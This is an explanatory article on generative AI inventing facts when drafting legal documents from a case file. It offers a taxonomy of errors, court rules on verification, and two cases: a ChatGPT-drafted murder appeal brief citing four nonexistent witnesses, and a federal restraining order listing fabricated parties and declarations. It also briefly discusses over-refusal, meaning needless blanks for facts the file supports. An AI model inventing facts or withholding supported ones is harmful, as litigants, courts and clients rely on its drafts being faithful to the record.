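# Preventing AI from inventing facts in legal documents drafted from a case file

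## Drafting from supplied facts, and why invented facts matter in litigation

Legal drafting from a case file means turning the materials of one dispute, such as a client's account, letters, contracts and transcripts, into a document that a court or an opponent will act on. Lawyers, judges, police officers and people without lawyers now give part of this work to generative AI, software that produces new text on request. The systems they use run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text. They draft quickly and fluently, but they sometimes add a witness, a date or a quotation that is not in the file.

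Public attention has gone mostly to a related problem, the citation of court decisions that do not exist. Invented facts need separate treatment because different people can catch them and different rules apply. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English Divisional Court dealt with lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI to produce "written legal arguments or witness statements" that nobody then checked.

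### One missing date

Suppose a tenant wants to sue a landlord over a leaking ceiling and asks an AI to draft the complaint, the document that opens a civil case in the United States. The tenant writes in a few notes that the ceiling leaked, the landlord heard about it and took weeks to act, and the water ruined a laptop. The tenant also supplies a tenancy agreement, a June 2025 receipt for a laptop costing $1,140, and a plumber's invoice to the landlord, dated 9 February 2026, for replacing a failed seal under the upstairs bath. The complaint has to state when the tenant told the landlord about the leak, because a landlord's duty to repair commonly begins with notice. Neither the notes nor the documents give that date.

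The notes and the three documents make up the *supplied record*, which is the set of documents and answers given to the drafting system for one matter. The system may take facts only from this record. The *faithfulness* of a draft is the degree to which the supplied record supports its factual statements. A perfectly faithful draft can still be wrong. If the tenant misremembers how long the repair took, the draft will repeat the mistake, and it is up to the tenant, a lawyer or the court to correct it.

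A draft of the complaint could depart from the record, or go beyond its bare words, in several ways.

| In the draft | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenant notified the landlord on 12 January 2026." | Fabrication | Nothing in the record supports the date |
| "The leak ruined the laptop, which the tenant needed for work." | Embellishment | The record supports the damage but not the use |
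| "The landlord admitted that the bath seal had failed." | Misattribution | The statement about the seal comes from the plumber |
| No mention of a clause in the tenancy agreement that notices must be in writing | Omission | The record contains a fact that matters and the draft leaves it out |
| "The landlord's delay breached the duty to repair." | Legal argument | The sentence applies law to facts, and needs legal authority as well as facts |
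| "The landlord knew of the leak by 9 February 2026." | Legitimate inference | The plumber invoiced the landlord for the repair on that day |

An embellishment is a small fabrication that adds detail to a supported fact. Reviewers can easily approve it because the rest of the sentence is true, but it can still do damage in a lawsuit. An added phrase such as "needed for work" suggests a claim for lost earnings, and the landlord's lawyer may well ask the tenant about it under oath.

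The hardest line to draw is between inference and fabrication. A workable test is whether a reader with the file could retrace the step without adding a fact. Inferring the landlord's knowledge of the leak from the invoice passes, because a landlord who receives a bill for repairing a leak knows about it. Using the note that the landlord "took weeks" to count back from 9 February and write "in mid-January" fails, because the file does not establish how many weeks, or whether the plumber sent the invoice on the day of the work. The legitimate inference gives only a latest possible date for the landlord's knowledge, and the tenant's complaint about delay depends on the date of notice, which remains unknown.

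When a fact is missing from the file, a careful drafter leaves a *placeholder*, a visible marked gap that a person must fill before anyone can use the document, such as "[date tenant told landlord: not in file, ask tenant]". This is a small case of *abstention*, or refusal, which means declining to write something because the record does not support it. Abstention can cover one field, a paragraph or a whole document. Declining to write something that the record does support is *over-refusal*, as when a system has the receipt for the laptop but leaves the price blank. A lawyer who keeps finding needless blanks will probably stop reading them carefully.

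Lawyers need some freedom in how they argue, but not in the facts they state. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Legal Fictions* that a lawyer might welcome text that strays from its input, for instance by cutting unnecessary information from an argument or proposing a new analogy. Neither change adds a fact. The tenant's lawyer can try a bold theory about why a landlord should be responsible for a bath seal, but the date of 12 January has to come from the case file.

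### How a model fills the gap

A language model takes all the text so far, including the instructions, the file and the draft already written, and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Dahl and colleagues describe this as a function that turns a prompt into a response, using a probability distribution learned from training text.

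A language model drafts by adding likely words to the text so far, which works well when the file contains the needed fact. If the prompt includes the receipt, the most likely continuation of "The tenant bought the laptop for" is the price on the receipt. But the model uses the same procedure when the fact is missing, and no built-in step checks the finished sentence against the file.

Take the words "The tenant notified the landlord of the leak on". In the legal documents from which models learn, a date nearly always follows. Some made-up figures show what this does. Say the model gives 97% of the probability to dates, spread so thinly that the likeliest single date has only 4%, and gives the remaining 3% to one phrase that admits the gap. (A real model builds a date from several tokens, month and day and year, but the arithmetic has the same shape.) The chance of getting some date is the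 sum over all of them:

P(some date) = P(1 January) + P(2 January) + … = 0.97

If the software samples in proportion to probability, it writes a date 97 times in 100. If it always takes the likeliest option, it writes a date every time, because the likeliest date has a probability of 4% and writing no date has a probability of 3%. Either way, the date is very probably wrong. The draft doesn't show these probabilities, so to a reader "12 January 2026" looks exactly like "$1,140".

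This is also why setting the *temperature* to zero, a common precaution, does little to prevent invented facts. Most systems have this setting, which controls how far the software strays from the likeliest token. At zero the output is, in theory, the same every time, so the software can still invent a date but would repeat the same one in each run.

Dates elsewhere in the file can also lead a model to write the wrong date. The invoice contains the date 9 February 2026, and a model that has just processed it may give that date a high probability in the notice paragraph too. The result would be a misattribution, which is harder to spot than a fabrication because a search of the file for "9 February" finds a match.

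None of this makes invention inevitable. Instructing a model to leave gaps visible makes it more likely to do so, and training can have the same effect, although accuracy-style scoring rewards a guess over an admission of doubt (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). How much an instruction helps has to be measured. Invention may be more likely when the file is thin. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people without lawyers, argues that hallucination, the usual word for false output of this kind, is likely when facts are sparse and the model does not abstain. It adds that vague or lay wording may make matters worse, and that the most worrying outcome is a model building on the user's own mistaken premise. These expectations are plausible but not measured, though they fit one result from Dahl and colleagues, who found that models often failed to correct a false legal assumption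 in a question. A blank for a date is similar, since it presupposes that a date exists.

In the best-known results from the study by Dahl and colleagues, models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Those questions were about the law, and the models are now several generations old, so the results do not show how often AI invents facts when drafting from a file. Dahl and colleagues treat unfaithfulness to supplied text as a separate category, "closed-domain" hallucination, which they did not measure. They expect it to cause particular problems in tasks such as summarising client intake information and drafting legal documents.

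### What a court has to go on

Statutes and decisions are public, so a judge can find the law without the parties' help, and anyone who doubts a citation can search for it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, includes a New York matter from January 2024 in which five of the six cases cited in a lawyer's reply were fictional or materially wrong. A basic search of Lexis, a commercial legal database, would have exposed the invented cases.

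Courts learn the facts of a case from the parties, through documents and testimony. A judge cannot look up in a library whether a tenant phoned a landlord on 12 January, and only someone with the case file can see that the date has no source. The opponent will often object to a false date, since the landlord presumably knows whether the tenant called. But some opponents never respond to the suit, kept no records, or are absent when a judge hears an urgent application. Others may not think a minor false date is worth disputing until the case depends on it.

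Procedural rules therefore make the signer responsible for the facts in a filing. Under US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11(b)(3), a person who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual contentions have evidentiary support. A contention without present support is allowed if the filing specifically identifies it as one that will likely have support after further investigation or discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other. The tenant's lawyer can therefore lawfully proceed without the date by marking it as unknown. If an AI fills in a date instead, the filing no longer shows that the date is unknown.

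Courts have applied the rule to invented facts as well as invented law. In one case that Charlotin summarises, counsel's filing attributed made-up quotations to the complaint, suggesting allegations that nobody had made. The court imposed a $2,500 sanction and ordered counsel to notify the State Bar of California. It treated counsel's lack of intent to deceive as irrelevant to whether a violation had occurred.

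England and Wales use a *statement of truth*, a declaration at the end of a claim or witness statement that the signer believes the facts in it are true. Anyone who makes a false statement in one without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court. A client who sincerely believes a fluent draft after only skimming it may escape contempt. Under the American Rule 11, the signer also vouches for the facts, but failing to inquire into them is itself a breach.

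A generated sentence can be correct and still not belong in a witness's statement. The statement is evidence, and it has value because the witness saw or heard what it describes. In US federal court, an affidavit (a written statement that a witness swears to be true) must rest on personal knowledge when a party uses it to seek judgment without trial. In English practice, a witness statement should be in the witness's own words where practicable.

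Westlaw Today (2025) describes a case in which a court excluded an expert declaration containing erroneous citations. The expert, who was on the side of Minnesota's attorney general, had drafted it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attorney general's office argued that the declaration's substance remained valid, but the court said that signing under penalty of perjury "is not a mere formality" and that the expert's unchecked use of AI had destroyed the expert's credibility. If a court can exclude a declaration with bad citations even when its sponsor still defends the substance, a court is unlikely to be more lenient about an invented event in a witness's account.

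Unsupported facts are harder to fix on appeal because, with narrow exceptions, appellate judges consider only the trial record (the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed in the court below). A party who puts an unsupported fact in an appeal brief usually cannot introduce new evidence for it. One murder appeal included four invented witnesses, none of whom could be found in the transcript.

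### Bans on generated evidence, and duties to check

Courts have mainly responded either by keeping AI out of certain documents or by holding the signer responsible for its output. The Supreme Court of New South Wales has done the first for evidence. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23 prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and bars it from expert reports unless the court gives leave, according to the consultancy KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI* (2024). The note also prohibits using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and requires affidavits to state that AI was not used in this way.

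The ban covers evidence but not most other drafting. Lawyers may still use AI for chronologies, summaries of documents and written submissions, though the author of a submission must verify that the authorities in it exist and are accurate and relevant. In the tenant's case, a Sydney lawyer could have a model list the events in the file by date, but not write the tenant's affidavit about the phone call.

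The Supreme Court of New South Wales said in *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) that it had consulted the state's barristers' and solicitors' associations before issuing the note, and that matching amendments to the civil procedure rules would take effect at the same time as the note. The note has applied in the Supreme Court and the state's District Court since 3 February 2025. The Local Court adopted it from 12 January 2026 in its *Practice Note* (2025), which extended the ban to the courts where people are most likely to appear without a lawyer.

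England has moved towards something similar for a narrower class of documents. In early 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on a proposal to require a declaration that AI had not generated the content of certain trial witness statements. For pleadings and written arguments, the group leaned towards relying on the lawyer who takes responsibility for them.

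American rule-makers have mostly preferred the duty to check, and most of them were concerned with false law. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. According to Demir, public comment closed on 6 August 2026 and the change was still awaiting adoption in October. Because it would amend the professional conduct rules, it would not bind people who represent themselves. The State Bar of Wisconsin reported in *Ethics Watch* that Florida has already adopted a rule under which lawyers who sign a pleading vouch for the legal authorities in it.

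The Texas Supreme Court's proposal in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would go further, at least on paper. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, would represent that they have "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy". As examples, the text says that legal citations, quotations and holdings (what a court decided) must not be fabricated. The version for appeals adds "record citations", the references that tie a statement in a brief to a page of the trial record. This matters here because a brief that invents a witness normally has to invent a page reference too. The trial-court version doesn't list record citations. Its general requirement of accuracy would seem to cover an invented date, but the official comment explains the provision in terms of false authorities, quotations and holdings. A separate clause on facts requires only that,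 to the best of the signer's knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the filing is not groundless.

The Texas court expected the change to take effect on 1 October 2026, after a comment period that ended on 1 September. Its list of orders (2026) showed no final approval by 22 September, and in October Demir still described the change as a proposal.

In June 2026, Connecticut's judges issued a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented filers to independently verify evidence as well as citations and legal authorities produced by generative AI, and a breach can end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, required human review of all filings that use AI, as Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human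 fact-check rule*.

A duty to check works reasonably well for facts in one respect, because the signer usually holds the case file and can compare the draft against it, which the court cannot do. But while a search can expose a false citation, catching an unsupported date requires the signer to look for a source for every sentence of a persuasive draft, which reduces the time the tool saves.

Bans also harm people without lawyers. A represented witness has a solicitor to turn their story into orderly paragraphs, but an unrepresented witness has to write alone, perhaps in a second language, and a chatbot is the nearest thing to help. Dahl and colleagues note the hope that cheap models might close part of this gap. Charlotin, who has catalogued more of these failures than anyone, told Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that AI has still been a boost for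 access to justice.

One reply is that a ban on invented facts takes away very little that people without a lawyer need. Although the law is hard to know without training, they can say what happened in their own flat, and a plain, badly spelled affidavit is worth more to a court than a polished one with a false date. They also have the most to lose from an invented fact, since they have no lawyer to catch it and will face the questions about it themselves. Despite their interest in access to justice, Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risks are highest for this group.

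I think this reply succeeds against letting a model generate a witness's account.

 

It is weaker against the ban on rephrasing. A tool that corrects grammar without changing the facts could help someone who writes English poorly. The New South Wales rule forbids that too, presumably because it is hard to show afterwards that the corrections did not change the facts.

### What the count of cases covers

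Charlotin's database is the usual measure of the problem. It listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year, as Demir reports. In 933 of them a filing cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, the legal counterpart of misattribution. The rise has been steep. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these figures for the United States from the database:

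| Year | US entries |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 37 |
| 2025 | 524 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 |

People without lawyers accounted for 405 of the 668 entries in 2026 and lawyers for 256. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted a US total of 1,492 by 12 October, including 885 from people without lawyers.

These are counts of decisions in which a court addressed the matter, and some of those decisions record only a warning. The counts do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed without challenge. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from judges learning what to look for.

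Charlotin's database does not count invented evidence separately from invented law. Its closest label, "Exhibits or Submissions", covers both evidence and the parties' own filings. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, three had that label, and nearly all the rest concerned only case law.

The entries under the label vary. In *Berg v. United Airlines*, a 2025 Colorado case, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed what Charlotin describes as an apparent AI-generated medical report, along with citations that the court could not find, and the court struck the filings. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, an expert had AI generate a 172-page valuation report. According to Charlotin's summary, the report contained wrong trade dates and asserted governance rights that did not exist, and the court excluded it as unreliable. Like the tenant's date, these errors could be checked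 only by a reader who had the underlying documents.

Three in 50 comes from a small sample and is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI errors that concern facts. A case enters the database only after a court has noticed a problem. Courts notice false citations easily, for the reasons above, but they notice false facts only when someone with the case file checks the document against it. The true share could be much higher, but we cannot tell how much higher from a list of court decisions.

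## A murder appeal with four invented witnesses

Oscar Renee Sandoval pleaded not guilty to murdering the mother of his children in southern New Mexico. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that he was convicted and, in 2025, sentenced to life. The verdict cannot date from 2026, as one later report said, because the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Case Pending as of September 1, 2025* already lists *State v. Sandoval*, No. S-1-SC-40845, with a statement of issues dated 3 April 2025. In New Mexico an appeal from a life sentence skips the intermediate court and goes straight to the Supreme Court, so this was Sandoval's one ordinary chance to have judges review the trial.

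Stephen Aarons, a private lawyer in Santa Fe with more than 40 years' experience, took on the appeal in 2025. The main document was the *brief in chief*, the appellant's opening brief. The state's appellate rules require it to summarise the trial, citing the record for each factual statement, before arguing that the trial court made a mistake. Aarons used ChatGPT to prepare the brief, then signed and filed it without verifying the facts or the law.

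In August 2026 the justices ordered Aarons to explain how apparently fabricated material had entered the brief, including "fictional statements" that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt. He appeared before them on 21 August. *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings". He said he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof" summary. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) reports that one justice asked whether he watched the news.

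The written order followed on 9 September, with all five justices concurring. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. The court found Aarons in direct contempt, meaning misconduct in a court's presence, and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board. The justices barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary proceedings end, and ordered him to pay $5,000 to the State Bar's Client Protection Fund within 30 days. They also struck every brief filed so far in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval. The order is nonprecedential, so it does not bind courts in later cases.

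### The honest-mistake defence

Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts, and that it was "an honest mistake". Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he knew the witnesses were invented. A lawyer who knew would be unlikely to have given four false names to a court that could check them against the trial record.

Justice C. Shannon Bacon, who called lawyers' reliance on AI hallucinations "an above-the-fold story every single day", did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Bacon told Aarons that he had either "buried [his] head in the sand" or taken "a gamble", and that neither was consistent with the code of conduct. According to *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output*, Aarons pointed out in mitigation that he had recently completed training courses on AI, but this did not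 help him.

Bacon's two options leave out a third plausible one. A lawyer could know that chatbots invent case law, which has received most of the publicity, and still think it safe to have one summarise a transcript, since the facts are in the file. But this would explain only why Aarons trusted the summary. An appellate lawyer new to a case needs to read the transcript anyway, to find the errors worth appealing, and would have to check a junior colleague's summary too.

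The court also faulted Aarons for showing too little remorse and "a lack of concern for his client", and the honest-mistake defence does little to answer that criticism. He admitted that he had not told Sandoval about the failure to verify, the misrepresentations in the brief or the proceedings he himself faced. He also had not given Sandoval copies of the court papers. He had spoken to the family but had not mentioned ChatGPT. "I just said there was a problem with a brief that I filed," he told the justices.

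### What it cost the client

Sandoval has to restart the appeal with a new lawyer. Kim Chavez Cook, a public defender, took over the case on 2 September, a week before the written order. Because the court struck all the briefing, someone has to go through the trial, choose the issues and write a new brief, rather than just correct the false passages.

The court expects to hear the case in its 2026–2027 term. It will decide that term's cases by 15 July 2027, according to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *NM Supreme Court hears cases in September to begin its 2026-2027 term* (2026). A decision on that date would come a little over 27 months after the statement of issues. Appeals are slow anyway, so only part of that time is due to the brief, but Sandoval is serving a life sentence while he waits, and he will not receive the $5,000.

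Striking the brief delayed Sandoval's appeal, but the brief could have done him more harm if nobody had noticed the errors. It contained false testimony that he had threatened a man named Danny Stanton, which is the kind of evidence a prosecutor wants in a murder case. A defence lawyer skimming the draft for claims that seem too good to be true would have missed this one because it hurt the client. The prosecution also has less reason to challenge an invented fact that helps its own side.

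### Invented people, and false testimony from real ones

Four of the witnesses in the brief did not exist: two police officers, Michelle Amarillo and an Officer Sanchez, and two other people, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. The order calls them "wholly fabricated witnesses", and Aarons admitted this.

The court separately listed three other people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. According to the brief, Danny Stanton testified to receiving the threats, Linda Stanton testified to the threats her husband received, and Mariah Chavez described the shooter's clothing and appearance, as did the nonexistent Marquez. At least one of the people misquoted was a real witness at the trial. Since the court treated the testimony as false, these are fabrications too, even though the names are genuine. They would be misattributions if another witness had said the same things at the trial.

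The brief also misrepresented two real decisions by the court where it was filed, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*.

Invented testimony attributed to a real witness is the hardest of these errors to spot. Stanton's name is on the witness list and turns up in a search of the transcript, so a lawyer who vaguely remembers that Stanton testified will probably read on. A glance at the list shows that Officer Amarillo never testified, but confirming that Stanton never mentioned threats can mean reading all of Stanton's testimony, including the cross-examination. Charlotin made a similar point about case law, telling Michigan Public (2025) that invented cases and quotations are easier to spot than a genuine, correctly cited case that does not support the argument.

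The false passages also supported each other. Linda Stanton's testimony confirmed Danny Stanton's, and Marquez and Chavez both described the shooter. Agreement between witnesses in a real trial is some reason to believe them, but in generated text it may mean only that the model was continuing its own draft. For example, after writing about a husband who was threatened, a model is likely to add a wife who confirms the threats.

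### What ChatGPT had to work from

Aarons told the court that he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, according to Scarcella. The model therefore had at least some of the record, but the brief still departed from it.

Aarons had supplied a transcript of the Sandoval trial, but the brief was not faithful to it. Uploading more documents does not guarantee faithfulness. If Aarons had asked for a summary without supplying any documents, the model could have produced one only by inventing it or by drawing on news reports. The remedy then would have been to supply the transcript, or to use a system that refuses to summarise a trial without one.

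It is unclear how much of the transcript the model processed. A hypothetical but ordinary five-day trial, with 200 transcript pages a day and 250 words a page, would produce 250,000 words, or roughly 330,000 tokens. Many chat products cannot take in that much at once, so they cut off the excess or search the file for passages that look relevant. The user would see what looked like a complete summary whether or not the model had the whole transcript. If the model had only part of the Sandoval transcript when it described the shooter, it was in the same position as the model drafting the tenant's complaint without the date of notice.

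The transcript may also have been poor. "Computer-generated" presumably means that speech-recognition software produced it, and such software can get names wrong and mix up speakers. A summary faithful to the transcript would repeat those errors. They could explain a witness's misspelled name or a statement credited to the wrong person, but they would not normally produce nonexistent witnesses or testimony that nobody gave.

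The brief also misdescribed two precedents, *Lopez* and *Manus*. Aarons told Reuters that he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial, which would not normally produce misdescribed precedents. According to the order, he admitted failing to verify both the facts and the legal authority in an "AI-generated brief", which suggests that ChatGPT did more than summarise. Unless he also uploaded the two opinions, the model may have described them from its training data. In that case, the brief could contain both testimony that departed from a supplied transcript and law written without any source.

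### Which check would have caught which error

No single quick check would have caught everything.

| Error in the brief | A check that catches it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony from Amarillo, Sanchez, Al-Jibury and Marquez | Matching every named witness to the list of people who testified | Reading the brief for consistency |
| Danny and Linda Stanton on threats | Comparing each statement with that person's testimony | Matching names |
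| Mariah Chavez on the shooter's clothing and appearance | Comparing the statement with Chavez's testimony | Matching names |
| The descriptions of *Lopez* and *Manus* | Reading the two opinions | Confirming that the cases exist |

Matching names is by far the easiest of the useful checks. A paralegal could do it in minutes, and a program can do much of it automatically. The comparison should be with the people who testified, because the lists of possible witnesses that lawyers usually file before a trial include some people who never do. It should also use full names and roles where possible. Sanchez is a common surname, so a crude search for "Officer Sanchez" could match another Sanchez in the file.

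The name check would probably have been enough to stop the filing. A lawyer who discovers that four witnesses do not exist is unlikely to trust the rest of the draft. The discovery about Marquez especially would have cast doubt on Chavez, who supposedly gave the same kind of evidence. But the check would have worked only because the draft contained such gross errors. If ChatGPT had invented only the threats to Danny Stanton, every name could have matched and the check would have found nothing wrong.

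Catching that requires comparing the summary with the transcript, which Aarons said he skipped. The comparison is much easier when each statement in the draft cites a page and line number, or a time in the recording. The checker can then look for the threats on the cited page instead of reading all of Stanton's testimony to show that they are missing. If the model invents the page number too, the passage will not be there. If a brief makes 60 statements about the trial and each takes two minutes to look up, the whole check takes two hours. New Mexico's rules already require the references, so the extra work is opening the pages.

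## A federal restraining order naming parties and declarations that did not exist

The invented facts in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* were in a judge's own order, which took effect as soon as the court issued it, whereas those in *State v. Sandoval* were in a lawyer's brief that the judges who read it could strike.

The case concerns House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Among other things, it bars them from requiring diversity training, and schools that repeatedly break it can lose state funding. A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025 (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). On 20 July, Judge Henry T. Wingate of the federal district court in Jackson blocked the law with a *temporary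 restraining order*, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

### What the order contained

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, later set out the errors. The table draws on Arrington and on Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026).

| In the order | What the appeals court found | Where a reader could check |
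|---|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs, including Mississippi Votes, the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University | None had ever been a party | The complaint |
| Two defendants, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education | Nobody had sued them in those roles | The complaint |
| A statement that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | No evidence supported it | The declarations and exhibits |
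| Four phrases quoted from the law: "institutional bias", "critical race theory", "race or sex scapegoating" and "race or sex stereotyping" | The law contains none of them | The text of House Bill 1193 |
| Declarations (signed written evidence) from four people | The four are not in the record and "may not even exist" | The list of filed documents |

The list of plaintiffs was the easiest part to check, because court filings often list the parties, as does the brief that the National Center for Youth Law (2026) filed in the appeal. Each name had to be checked against the actual parties, because a web search would have missed some of the false ones. The Mississippi Library Association, for example, is a real organisation, but it was not a plaintiff.

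At least two of the four phrases, "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating", were defined in Executive Order 13950, which President Trump signed in 2020 and many state bills later borrowed from. The restraining order's quotations therefore look more like text misattributed from another legal document than pure invention. A reader who follows the subject would also expect a law like this to contain these phrases, so the errors are easy to miss.

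The errors about the cancelled programmes and the four declarations were more serious than an extra name in the list of plaintiffs, because they concerned the evidence for granting the order. The extra name might have made no difference to the outcome. A plaintiff who wants a restraining order has to show that irreparable harm is likely without one, and programmes that universities had already cancelled would help to show it. Courts hear little or no live testimony at this stage, so plaintiffs usually prove such harm with declarations.

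### A web-search tool as a drafting assistant

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate about the order. Wingate (2025) replied that October through the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts. He said that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise publicly available information on the docket, the court's running list of filings and orders in a case.

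Perplexity is an AI search engine that finds web pages that seem relevant to a request and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links. Wingate did not say whether the clerk uploaded the complaint and the declarations or only asked about the case. Most federal filings are in a paid database, though free copies of some are online, while news stories and campaign groups' statements about a controversial law are free and plentiful. If the clerk only asked about the case, the search could therefore have returned mostly text about the dispute by people who were not involved in the lawsuit.

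This suggests how the false plaintiffs could have entered the draft. An article about House Bill 1193 might quote several organisations that oppose it, and a model asked to describe the lawsuit might then list them as plaintiffs. This is only a guess, because nobody has published the clerk's prompts or the tool's answers. The model could also have produced the names without drawing on any page.

Even accurate information from the web may not belong in a court order. If three universities really had cancelled programmes and a local newspaper had reported it, Wingate still could not have relied on that fact unless a party had put it in evidence or it fell within the narrow class of facts that a court may accept without proof. This restriction serves fairness as much as accuracy, because the state's lawyers can challenge a declaration that the plaintiffs have filed but cannot answer a web page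 that a clerk's software found and nobody disclosed.

A closed record also lets a reader show that a document is missing. If the supplied record for the Mississippi order had consisted of the complaint, the law and the filed declarations, a clerk could have checked the whole list and found that four of the cited declarations were not there. A web search can't establish this, because a document that doesn't turn up may simply not be online. Links don't solve the problem either, because a page that mentions the lawsuit can look like a source for a statement about who brought it.

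Limiting a tool to chosen documents removes the stray web pages, but the model can still invent, as ChatGPT did with the Sandoval transcript.

Wingate stressed that the clerk had not entered any sealed, privileged or confidential information into the tool. That addresses a reasonable concern about confidentiality, but the problem in this case was what the tool added to the draft.

### The correction, and the case that survived it

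The state's lawyers could see without any research that the order listed the wrong parties, because they knew whom they were defending and who had sued. On 22 July, two days after the order, they filed a motion asking the court to clarify or correct it. The next day the court removed the order from the docket and replaced it with a corrected version.

The appeals court wrote that the district court had replaced the order without explanation and had backdated the new version to 20 July. Wingate wrote that his clerk had preserved "an accurate history and chronology of the case" by entering a short order that granted the motion and by noting the replacement on the docket. These accounts can both be true, because the docket showed that a new order had replaced the old one but not how the old one had come to cite people who were not in the case.

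The state then asked the court to put the original back on the docket, marked as superseded. Wingate refused on 1 August and called the errors "clerical". *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reports that he also held that the court had no obligation to explain them. In the October letter he said he had removed the original because people might cite a flawed draft in later cases. A clear label on the old order would have addressed this fair concern. With the original off the public docket, readers could not compare the two versions. The appeals judges called themselves "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

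The corrected order still relied on a decision that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly from the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The news outlet Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson. The citation was still there when the appeals judges examined the order.

Courts usually find false citations more easily than false facts. In Jackson, however, the opponent had the file and reported the false facts at once, while the false citation went undetected for longer, although anyone with a legal database could have exposed it. Presumably the state's motion did not mention the citation, and the court worked from the motion.

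The state's lawyers had reason to check the parties, the law and the evidence against them, but no duty to proofread the judge's draft, so their list of errors may have been incomplete. Once they had shown that the document contained declarations from people unknown to the case, it was sensible to conclude that any sentence in it might be false, including those they had not mentioned. An invented witness, unlike an isolated typing mistake, is strong evidence that the drafting method was unreliable, and the same method produced the other paragraphs.

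Some made-up figures show how to estimate what a list leaves out. Say one reader finds 20 errors in a draft, and a second, working independently, finds 10, of which 8 are also on the first list. The second reader has caught 8 of the first reader's 20, or 40%. If that reader catches 40% of all errors, the 10 finds imply a total of

10 ÷ 0.40 = 25

The two readers together found 22 different errors, so about three remain. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot and both readers will miss them. If the second reader had found only errors already on the first list, the estimate of remaining errors would be zero. Any new error, such as *Cousins*, proves that the first list was incomplete.

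Fixing errors one at a time can also leave a finding without enough evidence. If an order cites four declarations for its finding that the law is causing harm, deleting them corrects the citations, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining evidence supports the finding. Wingate later wrote that by "clerical" he had meant that nobody had confirmed some of the information, and that the mistakes did not affect the order's "core legal reasoning" or its outcome. His explanation is hard to accept for mistakes in declarations offered as evidence, or in quotations from the law whose validity the court was judging.

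### Wingate's explanation and the new procedure

In the October letter, Wingate blamed the failure on "a lapse in human oversight". He wrote that every draft in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this early draft was docketed without that review.

This explains the first order much better than the second. Either the corrected order went through the normal review, which missed a nonexistent case, or the court skipped the review again, a day after the state had pointed out errors in the first order. In his letter, Wingate addressed the errors identified in the state's motion. He did not mention *Cousins*, which was not among them but which Mississippi Today had questioned three months earlier.

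His chambers now require a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff also print all cited cases from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach them to the final draft. The printing rule is a good one because it works even when no one suspects an error. A clerk who tries to print *Cousins* won't find it. But the rule covers only case law, so catching the 11 plaintiffs, the four declarations or the phrases that aren't in the law would still depend on the second clerk's care. A similar rule for facts would require the clerk to attach the page of the complaint that names the parties, the quoted sections of the law and every declaration that the draft cites.

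Catching ordinary slips also requires such comparisons. Wingate's letter twice gives the docket number as 21-cv-417, although the case began in 2025 and its number is 25-cv-417.

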